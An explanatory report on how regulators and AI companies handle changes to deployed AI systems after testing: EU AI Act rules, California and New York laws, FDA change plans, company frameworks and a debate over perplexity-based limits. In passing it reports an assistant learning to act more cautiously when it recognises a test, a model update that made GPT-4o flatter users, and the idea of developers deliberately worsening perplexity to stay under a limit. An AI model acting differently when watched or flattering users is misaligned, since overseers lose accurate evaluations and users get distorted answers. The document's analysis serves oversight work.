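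The talk also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks whether answers stay consistent when an irrelevant detail changes. A self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. A customer-service agent should apply the same refund policy whatever the customer's name is. Testers don't need to know the correct answer, and they can vary such details endlessly, which makes the test harder to memorise. But an agent that wrongly refuses every refund would pass, so the developer still needs some tasks with known answers.

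## Who has to review a change that is not a new model?

In most cases, only the company that makes the change has to review it. Laws in the EU and several American states require developers to document and assess new models, but they rarely require anyone to review an edited prompt, a new memory or a different tool. Medical devices have stricter rules, although the American regulator can approve a range of future changes in advance.

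### How long does an evaluation stay valid?

When a government institute tests a model before release, its report describes the model as it was when tested. If the model keeps learning after release, the report becomes less and less accurate. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative gives three ways this could happen to an imaginary coding assistant, none of which requires an attacker. The assistant could pick up methods of attack from legitimate security researchers. It could learn that users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, and so refuse less often. Or it could learn to recognise the formal, systematic questions of a test and behave more cautiously during one.

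Learning after deployment also weakens other tools of regulation. The published description of the model no longer fits, and investigators can't easily tell whether the original training or the later learning caused an accident. Auditors would need continuing access instead of a single visit.

The Oxford argument leaves out memory and retrieval because harmful text is easier to delete than a harmful pattern in weights. That is a good reason to treat the two differently when repairing a system, but not when deciding whether an earlier test is still valid. In Shao and colleagues' experiment, new memories and a longer system prompt cut a coding agent's refusals by almost half without any change to its weights, so an earlier test of the agent would have been badly out of date.

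The Oxford group wants evaluators to state how long their results remain valid. For a system with memory, an expiry date is probably less useful than a list of changes that would invalidate the results, because one user may save nothing in a month while another saves 40 notes in a day.

### What counts as a substantial modification in the EU?

The EU's AI Act has an explicit rule about changes after release, but it applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and critical infrastructure. It doesn't normally cover a coding assistant, so suppose the payments company also buys an AI system that ranks job applicants.

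CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a European think tank on regulation, explains the test. A change to a system already in use is a substantial modification if it meets both of these conditions:

1. The provider (here, the vendor of the hiring system) did not foresee or plan the change in its conformity assessment, the original check that the system meets the Act's requirements.
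2. The change either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Under the law, the modified system counts as a new one and needs a new assessment. If the payments company makes the change itself, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

Under an exception in Article 43(4), a change to a system that keeps learning is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. CERRE applies this to performance changes that come from user interactions, as long as they stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. Because the article refers to systems that learn and doesn't mention weights, it could plausibly cover a memory store too. The exception also gives vendors a reason to describe their future changes broadly, so that fewer of them need a new assessment.

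CERRE's examples show how unclear the boundary is. A personnel department might retrain the hiring system on the latest 12 months of applications, or use the vendor's settings page to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. Changing the settings resembles a prompt edit, because it affects who gets interviews without altering the code or training data. The vendor might also replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version. CERRE doesn't give a firm answer for any of these cases, but it suggests that new tools, altered filters and "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities" belong alongside fine-tuning on a list of changes that may affect compliance. The European Commission was still preparing its own guidelines when the paper appeared in June 2026. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave support or input to the series that includes the paper,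 and all would benefit from clear, narrow triggers.

The paper also describes a hospital with several linked systems. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the alarm threshold on the ward. The maker of the first system retrains it under a plan it declared in advance, so the update needs no new assessment. But the second system now receives scores on a different scale from those its maker tested, and its warnings may get worse although nobody changed it. A rule that assesses each system separately has no obvious way to address this fault.

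The Act is also unclear about testing updates on real users. It exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It provides a regulated way to run such tests on high-risk systems, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models, which developers routinely compare in A/B tests. A strict reading could hinder the gradual rollouts that Anthropic promised after its Claude Code faults.

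For most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, the provider carries out even a full reassessment itself. An independent body takes part mainly for certain biometric systems and for products that already needed outside approval, such as many medical devices.

None of these duties applies to the hiring system yet, because an amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules. The regulation took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Barnes & Thornburg's *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and August 2, 2028 for those in regulated products. The amendments also gave the Commission's AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*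 (2026).

### The one-third rule for general-purpose models

The EU has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The rules have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with its large pre-training run and includes everything the original developer does to the model afterwards. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that this later work includes fine-tuning and never produces a new model. By that standard, the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users would not have created a new model. The developer still has to keep its documentation up to date, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

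A customer who modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning will fall below this threshold and that a customer who exceeds it has duties only for the modification. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) points out that the threshold is hard to apply when the customer doesn't know how much computing power the original took.

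Training an adapter takes far less computation than the threshold. Suppose a model with 100 billion weights learned from 10 trillion tokens. Ordinary training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the original run needed 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and the threshold is a third of that, 2 × 10²⁴. If the customer trains an adapter on 50 million tokens of company code, at about four operations per weight for each token, the total is 2 × 10¹⁹, or 1/100,000 of the threshold.

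Live reinforcement learning is a harder case when the company doing it started from another developer's model, as Cursor did. Suppose each five-hour cycle uses 1/3,000 of the computing power used to train the original model. No single checkpoint would come close to the one-third threshold, but the updates together would reach it after 1,000 cycles, or about seven months.

The EU's code of practice for these models covers the fast layers more fully. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The code's safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, requires signatories to revise their risk report when a change materially undermines the report's conclusions. Its examples include further post-training and access to additional tools. If the company plans the change itself, it must finish the revision before release. A new tool could therefore trigger a review that the computing threshold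 would not, although the company is the first to judge whether the change is material.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "substantially modified" and leaves large developers to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide.

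The law also covers fewer models than its drafters may have expected. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). If that figure covers all the training the law counts, those models would not have needed a transparency report under SB 53 even when they were new. Prompts, memories and tools add no training, so they can't push a model over the threshold.

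Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws being prepared in the United States, Europe, Britain and China assumed that developers would improve AI mainly through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to other methods.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. New York will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, as California does, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. If a prompt edit led to such an incident, the developer would have to report it like any other cause, but only after the damage had occurred. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but a developer that replaced its weights every five hours could release about 1,750 checkpoints between audits.

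### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has more experience with this problem, because manufacturers often want to retrain the software in a medical device after it goes on sale. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires a new application. To avoid applying each time, the manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 divides the plan into three parts:

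- The description lists the changes the manufacturer intends to make, in enough detail for the FDA to judge them.
- The protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and the way updates will reach users.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release any update that stays within it and passes the tests. Updates outside the plan go through the normal procedure.

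An early example is Caption Guidance, which the FDA authorised in February 2020. The software analyses a live ultrasound scan of the heart and shows instructions for moving the probe, so that nurses without specialist training can capture usable images. Its manufacturer, Caption Health, included a plan for future changes. The FDA's rule for this type of device requires such a plan to state what size of change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and to give the measures and pass marks for testing the changes it allows.

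The vendor of the hiring system could write a similar plan for the system's memory. The plan might allow notes about the layout of application forms but forbid notes about groups of candidates. Every night, the software could rank pairs of old applications that differ only in the applicant's name, with and without the day's new notes. If the notes widened the gap between groups beyond a set limit, the system would discard them and alert the vendor. Such a plan might satisfy Article 43(4), because it fixes the permitted changes and their limits in advance.

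A plan for a general assistant would be much harder to write. Caption Guidance has one job, and specialists can judge whether an image is good enough. A chatbot may help with anything from tax returns to family quarrels, so its operator can't list every change in behaviour that would matter. A realistic plan would probably cover a few serious risks and leave the rest to ordinary testing.

### What triggers a review inside the companies?

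The large developers also have their own frameworks for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model and some changes to existing ones. It calls for a new review if allowing customers to fine-tune a model, or adding significant features, makes the earlier safety reports no longer applicable. It also calls for one when an incremental update brings unexpectedly large gains in capability.

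Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 requires a risk assessment when a new frontier model first goes to outside users. Later versions need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better.

Anthropic's May 2025 policy called for a full assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective computing power or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements in getting results from a model. The second trigger could include better prompts and tools, and it used calendar time because Anthropic had no good way to measure their effect. In 2026 the company replaced these triggers with risk reports every three to six months.

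Under all of these frameworks, launching a memory feature or a powerful new tool could count as a significant change, but a single saved note or one customer's adapter would not. The frameworks also focus mainly on dangerous new abilities. If an agent stops refusing requests it could always have carried out, it has gained no ability, so a trigger based on capability alone would miss the change. The three changes that made Claude Code worse in 2026 would not have triggered a review either, because they reduced the quality of its work.

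### Four changes under these rules

The table shows how the rules apply to four changes. The AI Act entries apply when the change affects a high-risk system, such as the hiring tool, and the postponed duties are in force.

| Change | AI Act's high-risk rules | EU rules for general-purpose models | SB 53 | Company frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New memory entry | No new assessment if the provider planned for such learning | Not a new model | No report | No review of a single entry |
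| System prompt edit | New assessment if it was unplanned and affects compliance or purpose | Same model; signatories of the code revise their report if the risk changes materially | Probably no report | Review only if capability or safeguards change a lot |
| Customer's adapter | The customer may become the provider | Far below one third | Probably no report | Offering fine-tuning can count; one adapter doesn't |
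| Five-hour checkpoint | No new assessment if it stays within a declared plan | Same model if the original developer trains it | Report only if the developer considers it substantially modified | Review only after a large gain |

In practice, the checkpoint gets the most scrutiny, since Cursor runs its own evaluations before each release. A memory entry gets the least, because the user may never read it and the operator usually can't inspect private notes one by one.

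Computing power and novelty are poor guides to how large an effect a change can have. The unauthorised edit to Grok's prompt in May 2025 required no training, yet it changed replies across a social network within hours. Under a threshold based on training, it would have counted the same as a spelling correction. The AI Act's test is better in this respect because it depends on the effect of the change, but whoever applies it has to measure that effect before knowing whether the law requires the measurement.

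### What would closer oversight cost?

The Oxford group suggests drift limits, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. Crossing the limit would automatically trigger a new evaluation. The distance would have to be based on behaviour, such as the share of harmful requests the model refuses, because adding a memory does not change the weights.

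Frequent behavioural testing is expensive. Detecting a three-percentage-point fall in an agent's success rate can take about 870 tasks. At Bhardwaj's estimate of $5 to $15 for a complex run, testing each of Cursor's roughly 34 weekly releases this way would cost between about $150,000 and $440,000 a week. Simple tasks cost far less. A large developer could afford the tests in either case, but a small company that edits its prompt every day could not. A sensible rule would therefore require the full test only for changes that reach many users or give the agent more power to act.

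Update logs are easier to produce than to read. The AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, including those that help identify a substantial modification. But if a million users each save one note a day and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each note, the work takes about 2,800 hours a day. Another model would have to do most of the reading, and users may not want anyone to read their notes. Logs are therefore most useful for finding the cause of a known fault.

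Compartmentalisation would separate the parts of a system that hold its safety behaviour from the parts that learn. A fixed core model with a memory store is already close to this arrangement, but Shao and colleagues' agent still lost almost half its refusals. Protecting the component that learned to refuse doesn't guarantee that it will still refuse when new text surrounds the request. The Oxford group's proposal to look inside the model has the same problem. If researchers found 50 internal features that produce refusals, they could check after every update that all 50 were still there, which would be faster than testing behaviour. But a memory can stop these features from activating without removing them, so the check would have to run with realistic memories in the context. The group acknowledges that mature tools for tracking such features through learning don't exist yet.

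Continuous certification would let regulators see the system's current state at any time. The nearest thing in practice is an outside evaluator with access to a company's internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions, but the public could check little of its reasoning.

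In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to go further by hosting evaluators from several independent organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as how well people oversee the company's AI agents. Evaluators who are there all year could notice a change between releases that an annual auditor would probably miss. Their instructions would determine whether they looked at prompt edits and harness updates, since the plan concentrates on the development of more powerful models.

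### Should a limit depend on how well a model predicts text?

In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic discussed another kind of trigger. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use it to inform shared safety standards. Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training turn it into an assistant. For a text of N tokens, the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss, is:

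L = −(1/N) × [ln p(t₁) + ln p(t₂) + … + ln p(t_N)]

Here p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, based on the text before it. The perplexity is e to the power L, and better predictions lower both L and the perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a log-perplexity of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

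OpenAI published this figure for 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Pretraining was therefore far from exhausted when Caputo suggested in 2025 that it might be hitting a wall, though other sources of improvement have also become important.

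Pachocki expects major new capabilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a proposal that developers commit to shared limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. The idea has some appeal as an early warning because developers can measure perplexity before anyone knows which abilities to test for.

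Companies divide text into tokens differently, so their models' losses per token can't be compared directly. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one quarter. If the first treats the word as one token, its loss is ln 4 = 1.39. If the second splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its loss is 0.69 per token, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, so a simple comparison would put its models closer to any limit than OpenAI's. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, and OpenAI employees replied that the adjustment would be easy. The models would still have to be tested on the same text.

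Commenters on that post also disagreed about cheating. Zach Stein-Perlman thought a developer could easily stay under the limit by making a model's perplexity look worse, with little damage to its useful abilities. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be simple but thought perplexity was harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), gave the company's answer on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the exchange of data, but objected that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, and used OpenAI's models to show the gap. The capability scores Faisal reports come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

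| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees the same pattern over a longer period. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that time came after pretraining. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

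These objections apply even more strongly to the fast layers. Pretraining loss is measured on the raw core model, so it stays the same whatever prompt, memory or harness a company adds later. GPT-6 Astra did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models than with the standard one, but a perplexity limit would not distinguish the two systems. Pachocki also mentions "other measurements", which could correct this, but perplexity alone could trigger a review only when the core model is new.

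Kaplan prefers to combine a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would verify the results. Lorica (2026) similarly argues in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that progress in monitoring AI systems deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Kaplan's capability score could reflect the gain from a better harness if testers used the harness customers have and repeated the test when it changed.
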